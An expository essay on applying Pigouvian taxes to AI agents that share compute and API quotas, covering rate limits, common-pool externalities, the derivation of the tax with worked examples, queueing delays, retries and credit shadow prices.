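# Pigouvian taxes on AI agents that share compute and API quotas, and how learning agents undermine them

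## Shared compute and API quotas as a common resource

A Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, is a charge on each unit of an activity, equal to the harm that one more unit does to everybody else. The usual examples are taxes on pollution and charges for driving into a crowded city. A driver who sets out at rush hour loses time in the queue and also delays everyone behind her, but without a charge she has no reason to count their lost time. With the charge, she drives only if the trip is worth the delay to others as well as to herself.

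Organisations now run several AI agents on the same computing capacity, where one agent's requests can delay or displace another's. Charging for requests seems the natural remedy, but it is complicated by the fact that these agents can change their behaviour once they have seen the price.

An AI agent here means a language model that works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes three steps in the loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools its software provides, and observes the outcome. It then starts again. Each turn sends text to the model and gets text back. Providers measure both in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. A long job may take an agent hundreds of turns, whereas a question typed into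 a chatbot may take one.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, and attributes the surge to agents. Some of the increase must come from customers OpenRouter won from elsewhere, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of growth across the market, but overall use is clearly rising.

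Few agents have their own supply of tokens. A program reaches a provider's model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider sets limits per customer rather than per program. Google, for instance, applies its Gemini limits to a whole project, so ten agents in the same project share one allowance even if each has its own key (the credential a program presents). All of a provider's customers also share its servers. Anthropic's API returns a separate error code, 529, when heavy traffic across all users overloads it, and a customer can receive this error while well within its own limit. An organisation that owns a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which these models run, has its own shared pool, where an agent's job waits behind those of other agents.

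All of these are common-pool resources, meaning that many users can draw on them and each user's consumption leaves less, or worse service, for the others. Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one with more than one agent, where the agents can affect what each other does or knows. By that definition, two agents that share a quota form a multi-agent system even if they never exchange a message or know of each other.

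### How rate limits work

A rate limit is a ceiling on how much a customer may use in a given period. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, part of its current developer documentation, lists three for each class of model: requests per minute, tokens sent per minute and tokens received per minute. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation using Claude Opus 5.5 may make 4,000 requests, send 2 million tokens and receive 400,000 tokens each minute. A hundred agents sharing that allowance can each receive 4,000 tokens a minute on average, or very roughly 3,000 English words.

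API allowances renew in different ways. Anthropic uses a token bucket (a "token" here is a unit of permission, not of text), which refills continuously at a steady rate, up to a maximum, while each request draws it down. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so an agent that sends twenty at once can hit the limit with most of the minute's allowance unused. Google's daily request quota resets at midnight Pacific time. An agent that drains a continuously refilled allowance holds up the others sharing it for seconds or minutes, but one that drains a daily quota at noon holds them up for the rest of the day.

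The provider's server rejects a request over the limit with error code 429, usually along with the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI advises developers to wait at least that long, to add a small random delay so that many programs do not all retry at the same moment, and to wait longer after each further failure. Failed requests also count towards OpenAI's per-minute limit, so an agent that keeps resending without a pause gets nothing done and uses up allowance that the organisation's other agents need. OpenAI also rejects traffic that grows too fast, even within the ordinary limits. Its rule of thumb is that a customer already sending a million tokens a minute should not increase that by more than 50% every fifteen minutes.

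A customer can divide its allowance. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation that may send 40,000 tokens a minute and caps one workspace (a subdivision of the account for a team or project) at 30,000. The rest of the organisation keeps the other 10,000 and can also use whatever the capped workspace doesn't. But Anthropic also lets the caps add up to more than the organisation's total, so two workspaces capped at 30,000 each would still compete for the same 40,000 tokens at busy times.

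Providers revise these limits frequently. For some weeks, OpenAI applied only a weekly cap to Plus subscribers' use of Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer projects. On 25 August 2026 it restored a second cap for every five hours, as Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported the same day. Mendes's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* quoted the two reasons given by the company's engineering lead for the products. New users were accidentally using up a week's allowance, and the shorter cap would "smoothen the load on our compute". The second reason is a congestion argument, like a city's case for spreading traffic over the day. Limits also loosen when capacity grows. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that, after a deal for all the computing power of a SpaceX data centre, the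 company had doubled the five-hour limits on its coding agent for paying subscribers and removed a peak-hour reduction.

### Credits that run out before the reset

Reid and colleagues use the example of an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of API credits. Each agent has its own task, and it makes sense for each to call the API whenever a call would help with that task. Together they empty the pool well before it resets, and then all the tasks stall, including those of agents that made few calls.

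To put numbers on the example, suppose ten agents share 1,000 credits a day. Each needs 100 credits for essential work, spread evenly over the day, and each of those credits produces one point. Each could also use another 100 credits on extras, such as checking an answer a third time, worth only 0.3 points a credit. If all ten do only their essential work, the pool lasts exactly until midnight and each agent earns 100 points.

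If one agent adds the extras, the pool runs out shortly before ten in the evening. That agent still finishes with about 118 points because it has worked at a higher rate all day, while the other nine drop to about 91 each. It has gained 18 points, and the rest have lost 82 between them. Economists call such a loss an externality, meaning an effect of one party's choice that falls on others and that the party does not take into account.

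The other nine face the same choice, and each does better by adding the extras, whatever the others do. Once all ten have added them, the pool is empty at noon and each agent earns 65 points instead of 100. An agent that went back to the essentials alone would make the pool last little more than half an hour longer and would end the day with 53 points. A situation like this, in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice, is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, and it can be bad for every agent involved.

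The harm from overuse is usually measured by the loss of welfare, the sum of all the agents' payoffs before any tax. An agent's payoff here is the value of its work to whoever it works for, less its costs. In the example, welfare falls from 1,000 points to 650. The agents draw 2,000 credits a day from a pool that yields the most at 1,000. This is over-appropriation, meaning total use above the level that maximises the combined payoff of all users.

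If one agent uses an extra credit on the day when everyone otherwise keeps to the essentials, the pool falls short by one credit of essential work, worth one point. The agent itself bears a tenth of that loss, and its colleagues bear the other 0.9 points. "Marginal" means "of one more unit", so these 0.9 points are the marginal external damage, the loss that one more unit of use by one agent causes to all the other agents together.

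The calculation also shows that Reid and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that no agent has an incentive to conserve. Each agent has a weak incentive because it bears a tenth of the loss itself, and in a small team this kind of incentive can be enough. With three agents and 300 credits, an agent whose two colleagues hold back earns 100 points if it also holds back and 97.5 if it does not. With four agents and 400 credits, an agent already earns more by taking the extras. The number of agents sharing a pool therefore matters a good deal, and organisations can add agents very cheaply.

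Agents with a single owner can still compete, because each works on its own task, often for a different person. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent may overlook the need to conserve unless its instructions mention it. Their example is hypothetical, but researchers have begun to put real models in a similar position. In *Worse Together* (2026), the agents of 4 to 16 users share an overnight token budget too small for all of them.

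Pools of this kind have existed on a large scale since 1 June 2026, when GitHub changed how it charges for its coding assistant, Copilot. It used to charge by the request, so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub (2026) called this "no longer sustainable" now that agents do so much of the work. Users now spend credits, worth one US cent each, according to the tokens they consume. The credits that come with an organisation's licences go into a common pool. In the example from GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*, a firm with 100 users on the Business plan shares 190,000 credits a month. When these run out, the firm must either pay for more at published rates or wait for the next billing cycle, with all its users locked out until then.

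Pooling keeps the credits that light users leave over from going to waste. But someone whose agents use 19,000 credits, the share of ten people, pays nothing personally and adds nothing to the firm's bill as long as the pool lasts. The new price per token is charged to the firm as a whole, and only for use beyond the pool.

### Who sets the price

Reid and colleagues list pricing, quotas and rationing among the ways to control the use of a shared resource. All of them need a regulator, which does not have to be a government.

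The organisation that runs the agents can set the charge. GitHub already lets administrators put a hard cap on what each user takes from the pool, and a firm could similarly charge its teams for what their agents use. The firm has good reason to get the price right because it bears the losses of all its agents. But its agents also add to the load on the provider's servers, which delays other customers, and the firm doesn't have the same reason to include those delays in the price.

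The provider is the obvious candidate to regulate the larger pool, because it sees that wider traffic and controls access to it. But a regulator who maximises welfare would charge only to change behaviour, since a tax payment is a transfer that moves money between parties without changing the total. A provider that maximises its own revenue charges to collect the payment, so it may keep a price high when the servers are half empty and another request would harm nobody. In the autumn of 2026, users of Grok Bot, an AI agent from Elon Musk's companies, found that they were hitting their limits unusually fast. Musk explained that the cost of serving it had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’*. A welfare-maximising regulator would also count the cost of serving, but would weigh it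 against the value of the agents' work to their users rather than against revenue.

A public authority could in principle consider all providers and customers, but it would start out knowing the least about who uses what.

Pigou's remedy is for the regulator to charge for each unit of use an amount equal to the harm that unit does to the others. In the example with ten agents, the charge is about 0.9 points a credit, and at that price no agent would spend credits on extras worth 0.3. The textbook case for the remedy assumes that users take the price as given and settle on the use that suits them best. A learning agent changes its use over time in response to the payoffs and prices it has seen, and it may not settle, or its own behaviour may move the price. It is therefore unclear whether a price equal to the harm done to others still works when the users learn.

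## Pigou's tax and why it restores efficiency

The case for taxing users that take the price as given and whose behaviour settles down is about a century old. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, starts from the fact that people in business are interested only in the part of their product that comes to them, which he called the private net product. The social net product also includes any good or harm to everybody else, and the two can differ widely. A landowner who keeps game for shooting doesn't count the rabbits that overrun the farm next door, and a motorist doesn't count the wear on the road. Pigou called such effects "uncharged disservices" and thought the state could correct them by taxing the activities that cause them. He saw the British duty on petrol, which went towards the roads, as a partial attempt to do this.

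Economists usually associate the tax with Pigou's example of two roads between the same two places. Pigou wrote that, left alone, cart drivers divide between the roads so that driving is equally troublesome on both. But one road may be so crowded that moving a few carts to the other would make driving much easier for those that stay, while hardly slowing anyone on the other road. A tax on the crowded road would move them. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) traces the history of this passage. Pigou meant it to show that any competitive industry whose costs rise as it grows will produce too much, even if it does no harm it isn't charged for. Other economists showed that this general claim was wrong, and he dropped the roads from the second edition. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s because drivers on a crowded road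 do cause harm they aren't charged for. One of these economists, A. A. Walters, suggested in 1954 that drivers should need a special licence for central London in working hours, and London introduced a very similar scheme in 2003.

Pigou's mistake, counting a transfer as a loss, is easy to repeat with shared compute. When a growing industry bids up the rent of land, landowners gain what tenants lose, and the economy as a whole is no poorer. Similarly, an agent whose demand raises the price that others pay a provider only moves money from them to the provider. If its demand delays the others' work, the delay is a real loss, and the tax should cover only that loss.

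### Roads and fisheries without an owner

Knight (1924), in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, answered that a private owner would charge the right amount without state help. In his version of the example, one road is wide and rough and never gets crowded, while the other is good but narrow. Suppose that 100 trucks make the trip. The rough road always takes 60 minutes, and the good one takes 20 minutes plus half a minute for every truck on it. Truckers choose the good road as long as it is quicker, so 80 of them end up there. It then also takes 60 minutes and saves nobody any time. With only 40 trucks, the good road would take 40 minutes and save each trucker 20 minutes. That is 800 minutes in all, the most the road can save. One more truck would delay the other 40 by half a minute each, so the right toll is worth about 20 minutes.

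A private owner would set the same toll. No trucker will pay more for the good road than the time it saves is worth, so the most the owner can collect is the value of the total time saved, which is largest with 40 trucks. This argument depends on the rough road, which limits what the owner can charge because it is always available and always takes the same time.

Fisheries open to everyone have the same problem as the good road that saves nobody any time. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the sea's resources yielding no rent, meaning income beyond the cost of the boats, gear and labour. If anyone may fish, boats keep joining until the average catch only just covers the cost of catching it. "This is why fishermen are not wealthy", Gordon wrote, although he thought the fisheries were the richest resource people had.

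In the better-known account of such losses, "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin blames population growth and people's freedom to do as they like. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, argues that Hardin got the cause wrong. In Gordon's analysis, the value is lost because nobody has the right to exclude others, and competition between as few as two users can eliminate part of it. Karpoff adds that when users' costs differ, some of the value remains because the more efficient users still earn something.

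Karpoff prefers clear ownership as the remedy. A tax replaces the toll an owner would charge, and it can work where nobody owns the resource or the owner has aims other than efficiency.

### Deriving the tax

Consider any number of agents that share a resource. Agent i uses an amount xᵢ and earns a payoff uᵢ, which depends on its own use and on everyone else's. It does best to increase its use until one more unit would add nothing to its payoff. In the notation of calculus, this is its first-order condition:

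∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = 0

The left side is the change in the agent's payoff for each extra unit of its own use, with the others' use held constant. Now imagine a planner who chooses everyone's use so as to maximise welfare. The planner also counts the marginal external damage of agent i's use, written Dᵢ, and so has a different condition:

∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ − Dᵢ = 0

An untaxed agent keeps using the shared resource until the next unit is worth nothing to it. The planner would stop it earlier, when the next unit's value to the agent has fallen to Dᵢ. Each unit the agent uses between these two points benefits it less than it harms the others.

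Suppose the regulator charges t for each unit. The agent now maximises uᵢ − txᵢ, and its condition becomes:

∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ − t = 0

If t equals Dᵢ at the planner's optimum, the agent's condition and the planner's are the same there. When all the others use the efficient amount, agent i can do no better than use the efficient amount too, provided each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. The same is true of every agent, so efficient use is a Nash equilibrium under the tax, and the regulator doesn't have to tell any agent how much to use.

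On many shared resources the harm is a cost per unit, c(X), that rises with total use X. One more unit by agent i raises that cost by c′(X), the slope of c, on each of the X − xᵢ units that the others are using. The tax is then:

tᵢ = (X − xᵢ) × c′(X), at the optimum

The heaviest user therefore pays the lowest rate per unit, which may look unfair. The rate is lower because more of the congestion this user causes falls on its own work, and it already takes that part into account. When the agents are identical, the same rate applies to all of them.

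### Four agents

In this example, four agents each have a pre-tax payoff of 70x − x² − xX, where x is the agent's own use and X is the total use by all four. Each unit of use is worth 70 points before the other two terms are subtracted. The x² term reflects that an agent does its most valuable work first, so later units are worth less. The xX term represents congestion, since each unit that any agent uses lowers the value of every unit in use by one point.

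If the other three agents use Y in total, then X is x + Y and the agent's payoff is 70x − 2x² − xY. This payoff is highest when 70 − 4x − Y = 0. All four agents face the same problem, so Y = 3x and the condition becomes 70 = 7x. Each agent uses 10 units, and total use is 40. Each earns 700 − 100 − 400 = 200 points, and welfare is 800.

A planner would consider all four agents changing their use together. If each uses x, each earns 70x − x² − 4x², or 70x − 5x², which is highest at x = 7. Total use is then 28, each agent earns 245 points and welfare is 980. The agents had been using 12 units too many, which lowered welfare by 180 points.

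At the optimum, the other three agents use 21 units in total. One more unit used by the fourth agent lowers the value of each of those units by one point, so the marginal external damage is 21 points, and the tax is set at that amount per unit. With the tax, the agent's condition becomes 70 − 21 − 4x − Y = 0. Since Y = 3x, this gives x = 7, which is the planner's optimum.

The table compares this charge with others that a regulator or an owner might set.

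| Charge per unit | Use per agent | Total use | Welfare | Each agent's payoff after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 800 | 200 |
| 21 | 7 | 28 | 980 | 98 |
| 28 | 6 | 24 | 960 | 72 |
| 30 | 5.7 | 22.9 | 947 | 65 |
| 35 | 5 | 20 | 900 | 50 |

A regulator who measured the damage before the tax starts, when the other three agents use 30 units, would set a charge of 30. That is too high because the damage shrinks as the agents cut back, which is why the tax is defined at the efficient level of use. Small errors do little harm, and a rate of 19 or 23 would lower welfare by less than 2 points. In this example, any charge below 42, twice the right one, is better than none.

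The last column shows that the tax alone leaves each agent worse off. With the right tax, each agent pays 147 of its 245 points and keeps 98, less than half of the 200 it had when everyone overused the resource. Welfare rises only because it includes the 588 points the regulator collects. If the regulator keeps that revenue, every agent (or its owner) has good reason to oppose the tax. If the regulator gives each agent a fixed 147 points back, each ends up with 245, and all four are better off than they were without the tax.

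The refund must not depend on the agent's own use, which is easy to get wrong in a small group. Suppose the regulator divides the revenue equally among the four agents. Each agent then gets back a quarter of its own tax, so its net tax on an extra unit is 15.75 points instead of 21. Use rises to 7.75 each and welfare falls to about 969. The regulator can avoid this by giving each agent a third of the tax collected from the other three. This also returns exactly the amount collected, even when some agents use more than expected.

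An owner who can charge only by the unit and wants as much revenue as possible would set a charge of 35. This raises 700 points instead of 588, but it leaves welfare at 900, which is below the maximum though still above the 800 with no charge. Knight's road owner could not do this because truckers could always take the rough road, whereas the four agents have no alternative to the resource.

### Large users and crowds

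The charge of 28 in the table comes from the usual formula for road tolls. McDonald derives the efficient toll by multiplying total traffic by the increase in each vehicle's cost when one more joins. This includes the cost to the vehicle that just joined, which makes almost no difference on a busy road but a large one among four agents. Total use at the optimum is 28 units, but 7 of those belong to the agent paying the charge, so the formula charges it for harm to itself that it already counts. Each agent's use falls to 6 units, and welfare falls to 960.

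A single user harms nobody else, so it should pay no tax, but the formula for a crowd would charge it 17.5 points per unit. With a hundred agents like those in the example, the right tax is about 34.3 and the formula gives 34.7, so the regulator could use either.

The need for a tax also grows with the number of agents. Without a tax, the four agents keep 800 of the 980 points that the resource could yield. Twenty agents would keep 371 of 1,167, and a hundred would keep 92 of 1,213, which is close to Gordon's fishery, where competition uses up all the value. A small team sharing a quota may therefore lose too little to justify the trouble of a tax, while a provider with thousands of customers may lose most of the value of its shared capacity. A regulator who uses the road formula will also overcharge small teams the most.

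### Bargaining instead of a tax

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued against the idea that whoever causes harm should pay for it, because harm is reciprocal. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would spare the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so Coase argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

Coase then argued that the two sides could often find the best outcome by themselves. In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and the third steer in the herd destroys $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. Liability affects who pays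 whom, but the size of the herd is the same.

The four agents could in principle also strike a deal. When each uses 10 units, an agent that gives up one unit loses 2 points, while each of the other three gains 10, so they could compensate it and still come out ahead. However, all three gain from the cut whether or not they contribute, so each would rather let the others provide the compensation. An agreement would also need enforcement. Once the others have cut their use to 7 units each, an agent that goes back to maximizing its own points will use 12.25 units and earn about 300 points, instead of the 245 it would earn by using 7.

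Coase knew this, and he listed the steps in making a bargain: finding the people to deal with, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. He wrote that these steps are "often extremely costly", and he thought government regulation was most likely to help when many people are involved, as with smoke. A provider's customers don't know one another and couldn't tell whose requests were delaying theirs, so bargaining among them is hard to imagine. Bargaining is a more realistic option for a handful of agents that can exchange messages. Coase also pointed out that a firm can replace bargains with orders. A company that owns all the agents on a cluster could tell each one how much compute to use, if it knew enough about their work.

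Coase also objected to the tax itself. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, the factory could install equipment to prevent it for $90, and the residents could avoid it by moving away at a cost of $40. With a tax of $100, the factory installs the equipment, and society spends $50 more than necessary. Part of this problem disappears if the regulator measures damage at the efficient outcome, as the derivation requires. At that outcome the residents have moved, so more smoke hurts nobody and the tax is zero. Coase accepted that a tax based on the overall loss of production would avoid the waste, but he could not imagine how anyone would collect the data, which would require detailed knowledge of what each person wanted.

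Shared compute is in one respect an easier case than the factory, because the agents that suffer from congestion also cause it, and all of them pay. An agent whose work can wait until night avoids the daytime charge by waiting, so it has the incentive to get out of the way that Coase's residents lacked. Coase's point about data still applies in full, since the calculation for the four agents assumed that the regulator knew their payoffs.

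### A laboratory test with people

The derivation also assumes that users reach the Nash equilibrium, which people don't always do. *An Experimental Test of the Pigovian Hypothesis* (Delaney, 2009) reviews earlier laboratory experiments on common-pool resources. In some, people overused the resource by more than the equilibrium predicts, and in others by less. In a series by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, people's choices never settled. If people don't reach the equilibrium without a tax, there is little reason to expect them to reach the new one under a tax.

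Delaney therefore ran a simpler experiment at Georgia State University. Participants played in fixed groups of three for 21 rounds, for real money. In each round, everyone had ten tokens to divide between a red investment, which paid nothing, and a blue one, which was the shared resource. Each blue token paid 36 cents, minus one cent for every token the whole group had put in blue. At equilibrium, players who care only about their own earnings each put in 9 tokens and earn 81 cents a round. If all three put in 6, each earns 108 cents.

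In the first session, the red investment paid 12 cents a token during the seven middle rounds. This was the Pigouvian rate because, at the optimum, the other two members together have 12 tokens in blue and lose a cent on each when somebody adds one more. Delaney subsidised red, the alternative, instead of taxing blue, the shared resource, so that people's feelings about taxes and losses would not affect the result. Every token had to go to one colour or the other, so paying 12 cents more for red changed the choice just as a 12-cent tax on blue would have.

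On average, people put 8.5 tokens into the shared resource in the seven rounds before the subsidy and 5.9 during it. After the subsidy ended, the average rose to 9.1. The theory predicts 9, 6 and 9. Use was drifting upwards over the session as people learned the game, so the drop during the subsidy went against the trend and is hard to attribute to anything else.

A second session tested whether information could have the same effect. In its middle rounds, participants learned how much the group had earned, how much it could have earned, and how to earn that much. Use fell to 6.75 tokens in the first of these rounds but soon rose again, averaging 7.8 over all seven. Participants in this session also learned more slowly and had not fully reached the equilibrium by round 21. Across both sessions, those who had played more practice rounds tended to come closer to it.

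These results support Pigou, but they come from a favourable setting. The subsidy session had only seven groups after Delaney excluded one in which a graduate student had filled an empty place. Participants also gained money from the subsidy, whereas a tax with no refund would have left them worse off, and people might well react differently to such a tax. Delaney also built much of what the theory assumes into the design: an on-screen calculator showed participants what each choice would earn, they could not talk to one another, they received their own earnings in cash, and the rate stayed the same whatever they did. Even then, they needed a number of rounds to reach the equilibrium.

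### What the result depends on

The proof that the tax restores efficiency holds under six conditions. An organisation that charges its agents for compute or API calls can't assume that any of them is met.

- The regulator knows the marginal external damage at the efficient level of use. For the four agents this meant knowing their payoffs, because the figure of 21 comes from a situation that nobody has yet observed.
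- The agents have a single stable equilibrium under the tax, and they reach it. Stable means that after a small disturbance their use returns to where it was. The derivation shows only that an agent has no reason to move away from 7 units once all the others are there, and leaves open how they would get there from 10.
- Each agent is price-taking, which means that it treats the tax rate as fixed, whatever it does itself. That is reasonable under a fixed tax, a rate that the regulator computes once and then holds. With a tracking tax, which the regulator recomputes from the use currently observed, an agent may find that it can influence the rate.
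- The agents don't collude. Each one maximises its own payoff, and the tax supplies the concern for the others that is missing. Agents that already act together take the damage into account without it.
- Each agent bears the charge, in the sense that the payment lowers whatever the agent is trying to maximise. A bill that goes to a finance department will not change the behaviour of an agent that has only been told to finish its task.
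- The charge applies to everything that does harm. If it covers one API while a second one draws on the same servers free of charge, agents can move their requests to the second and delay one another as much as before.

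## What one more request costs the other agents

For the four agents, the damage of 21 points a unit came from an invented payoff formula. A regulator of real compute has no such formula, so it has to work out the damage by observing how many requests arrive, how long they take, how many the server refuses and how much of an allowance is left.

### A queue

In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random at a single server, λ per second on average. The server can handle an average of μ per second, and handling times also vary at random. If λ is less than μ, the average time from a request's arrival to its answer is 1/(μ − λ) seconds. Requests sometimes arrive in clumps, so a line forms even when the server has spare capacity on average. Hassin and Haviv explain in *To Queue or Not to Queue* that this is why a charge can raise welfare even when demand is below capacity.

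Multiplying the average time by λ gives the total time that all requests spend in the system, λ/(μ − λ). One more request per second raises this total by μ/(μ − λ)². The extra request itself accounts for 1/(μ − λ) of the increase, and the rest falls on the others:

delay to others = λ/(μ − λ)²

For a server that can handle 100 requests a second, the figures are:

| Requests per second | Own delay (seconds) | Delay to others (seconds) |
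|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 95 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

As the load rises from 80 to 95 requests a second, the sender's own delay quadruples, while the delay it imposes on others grows nineteenfold. An agent that watches its own response times would hardly notice the harm it does. The last column assumes that each sender accounts for a small share of the traffic. For an agent that sends a third of the traffic, the marginal external damage is two thirds of the figure shown.

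The regulator converts seconds of delay into a tax by multiplying them by the value lost per second. Suppose each request is worth one point to its sender and loses one point for each second of delay. With free access and plenty of demand, agents keep adding requests until there are 99 a second. Each request then takes one second, and nobody gains anything, as in Gordon's fishery. Welfare is highest at 90 requests a second, when each takes a tenth of a second and yields a gain of 0.9 points, for a total of 81 points a second. The right tax is 0.9 points per request.

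A regulator who measured the damage before introducing the tax would find 99 points, which is 110 times the right rate. Measuring too early did little harm among the four agents, but on a crowded queue it would lead to a tax so high that nobody would send any requests.

### Naor's toll

Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, considered customers who can see the line before deciding whether to join. They all get the same reward from being served, lose the same amount per unit of time waiting, and leave for good if they don't join.

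Suppose a request is worth 12 points, and waiting subtracts one point for each place in the line, including the agent's own. An agent that finds eleven requests ahead of it would take the twelfth place and break even. Naor assumes that it joins, so the line can grow to twelve. But each request that joins lengthens the wait for those that come later. If requests arrive as fast as the server can handle them, Naor's formula gives four as the best maximum length. A toll between 7 and 8 points keeps the line to four, because an agent still gains by taking the fourth place but would lose by taking the fifth. The agents and the toll collector together then gain 7.6 points in the average time it takes to handle one request, compared with 5.1 without the toll.

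Naor's toll varies less with traffic than the table might suggest. It is between 5 and 6 points with half as many arrivals and between 8 and 9 with twice as many. Agents that see a long line stay away on their own, so the toll only has to correct for the delay they cause others. An agent that calls an API usually can't see the line, so the price has to do more to discourage requests.

Hassin and Haviv also describe an alternative to the toll. The server always takes the newest request first, interrupting older ones if necessary. A request at the back of the line then delays nobody, so its owner withdraws it exactly when that is best for the group. However, an owner could cheat by withdrawing a request and resubmitting it as new, which would take a program almost no effort.

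### Servers that work in batches

Language model servers usually process many requests together, adding a token to each answer at every step, so an extra request slows the others down rather than making them wait for it to finish. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) fitted a formula to GPU timings for batches of up to 64 requests. The time per token rises linearly with batch size, so each extra request adds about the same delay to every other request, much as in the four-agent example.

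*Late but Valuable* (2026) reports measurements from a single GPU running a small open model. As bursts grew from 8 to 56 requests, the estimated speed of each request fell from 39 to 18 tokens a second. Long reasoning answers arrived 48 seconds later on average, but seven-token answers were barely slowed by the reasoning requests running beside them. The slowdown therefore depends on the kinds of requests in the batch as well as their number.

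An agent can also take up several places in a batch with one request. *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving* (2026) considers requests that split into parallel branches to finish sooner. The extra branches lengthen each step for every request in the batch, but only the requests that branched get more done. A flat tax per request would not account for these branches, and would charge the same for a one-word answer as for a long report. *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (2022) describes a better approach, which is to charge each job for the expected cost its service time imposes on others.

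With batching, the harm to other agents grows more gradually than in the simple queue, but only until the batch is full. After that, new requests have to queue for a place.

### A limit that turns requests away

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to reject new tasks when a queue is full instead of letting it grow. Rate limits work in a similar way. Suppose a service can do six jobs a minute and chooses at random when more than six agents ask. If five have asked, a sixth request harms nobody, and the right tax is zero. A seventh request reduces each agent's chance of being served to 6/7. The other six agents can then expect about 5.14 jobs between them instead of 6, so the harm from one more request jumps from zero to 6/7 of a job.

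If all seven jobs are worth the same, the newcomer gains exactly what the others lose, so welfare doesn't change. Welfare falls when a less valuable job pushes out a more valuable one. With six jobs worth 10 points each and a seventh worth 2, the draw yields 53 points on average, whereas the first six alone would yield 60. Any charge between 2 and 10 points per completed job would keep the seventh out and the others in. To set the charge in this case, the regulator needs to know roughly, but not exactly, what the jobs are worth.

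### What retries add

Agents usually try again after a refusal. Suppose that for the next hour exactly six new jobs arrive every minute, filling every slot, and that a spare slot opens only after that. One extra request leaves one job unserved in the first minute. That job competes with the new ones in the second minute, again leaving one unserved, and this repeats for the whole hour. The total delay is 60 minutes. The extra request itself waits only 10 seconds on average, so the other agents bear the remaining 59 minutes and 50 seconds.

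In this example the retries only pass the delay from one agent to another. Retries do more harm when failed attempts also use capacity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested this on vLLM, a program for running language models. They sent it calls at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60% for twelve minutes. Callers gave up on an attempt if they had no complete answer after two minutes. Without retries, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. When callers could retry up to three times, vLLM delivered no complete answers to the roughly 1,200 calls that arrived in those twelve minutes. If each call makes four attempts, traffic at 60% of capacity becomes 240%, and the overload sustains itself.

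Stopping work on abandoned calls helped, but it never restored service. The engine typically started on a retry less than half a second before the caller gave up again. Connecting each retry to the work already under way for the same call worked better. The engine then delivered every call, although some were late.

Retries can keep a rate limit exhausted even when the server refuses them immediately. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 callers that switch at once to a backup provider with a limit of 15 requests a minute. If each waits exactly two seconds after a refusal, they all retry together and the limit stays exhausted. Retries also multiply when one service calls another. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) calculates that three layers, each allowing three retries, can multiply the load by 2.85 if 30% of attempts fail and by 6.59 if half do.

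A poor answer can also lead an agent to send another request. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) gives an example in which a busy provider tries to reduce its server's load by switching users from a model that takes 100 milliseconds per answer to a weaker one that takes 60. The weaker model fails 60% of the time, and 80% of those failures lead to another attempt. Each task then takes an average of 1.92 attempts and 115 milliseconds, so the switch increases the load.

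The damage from one request therefore depends partly on how other agents' software handles failure. A regulator who taxes only completed jobs leaves failed attempts untaxed, even though they may be keeping the server overloaded.

### A pool that refills

A pool of credits that resets at midnight causes no delay until it runs out. A credit spent at noon harms other agents only if one of them would have needed it before midnight. The cost, which economists call the credit's shadow price, is the value of the later work that can't be done without that credit.

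Suppose each job takes one credit, and four more jobs will arrive before the reset. Each is equally likely to be worth 10 points or 2. If the pool holds five credits, an agent can spend one now and leave enough for all four later jobs. If the pool holds four, spending one means that one later job can't be done. That job will be worth 2 points unless all four are worth 10, so the expected loss is 2.5 points.

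| Credits in the pool | Cost to later work of spending one now |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 9.5 |

The shadow price rises as the pool empties because the jobs that lose out are increasingly likely to be valuable. At these prices, an agent runs a job worth 2 points only if at least five credits remain, but always runs a job worth 10. If nobody spends anything, the price falls as the reset approaches. With two credits left, it is 7.5 points when four jobs are still to come, 4 points when there are two, and zero when there is one. Credits that expire at midnight should therefore be free in the last minutes if more remain than the agents will need. A token bucket is likewise free to use whenever it is full, because any further refill would be wasted.

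The tax should be slightly lower than the shadow price, because some of the later work belongs to the agent spending the credit.

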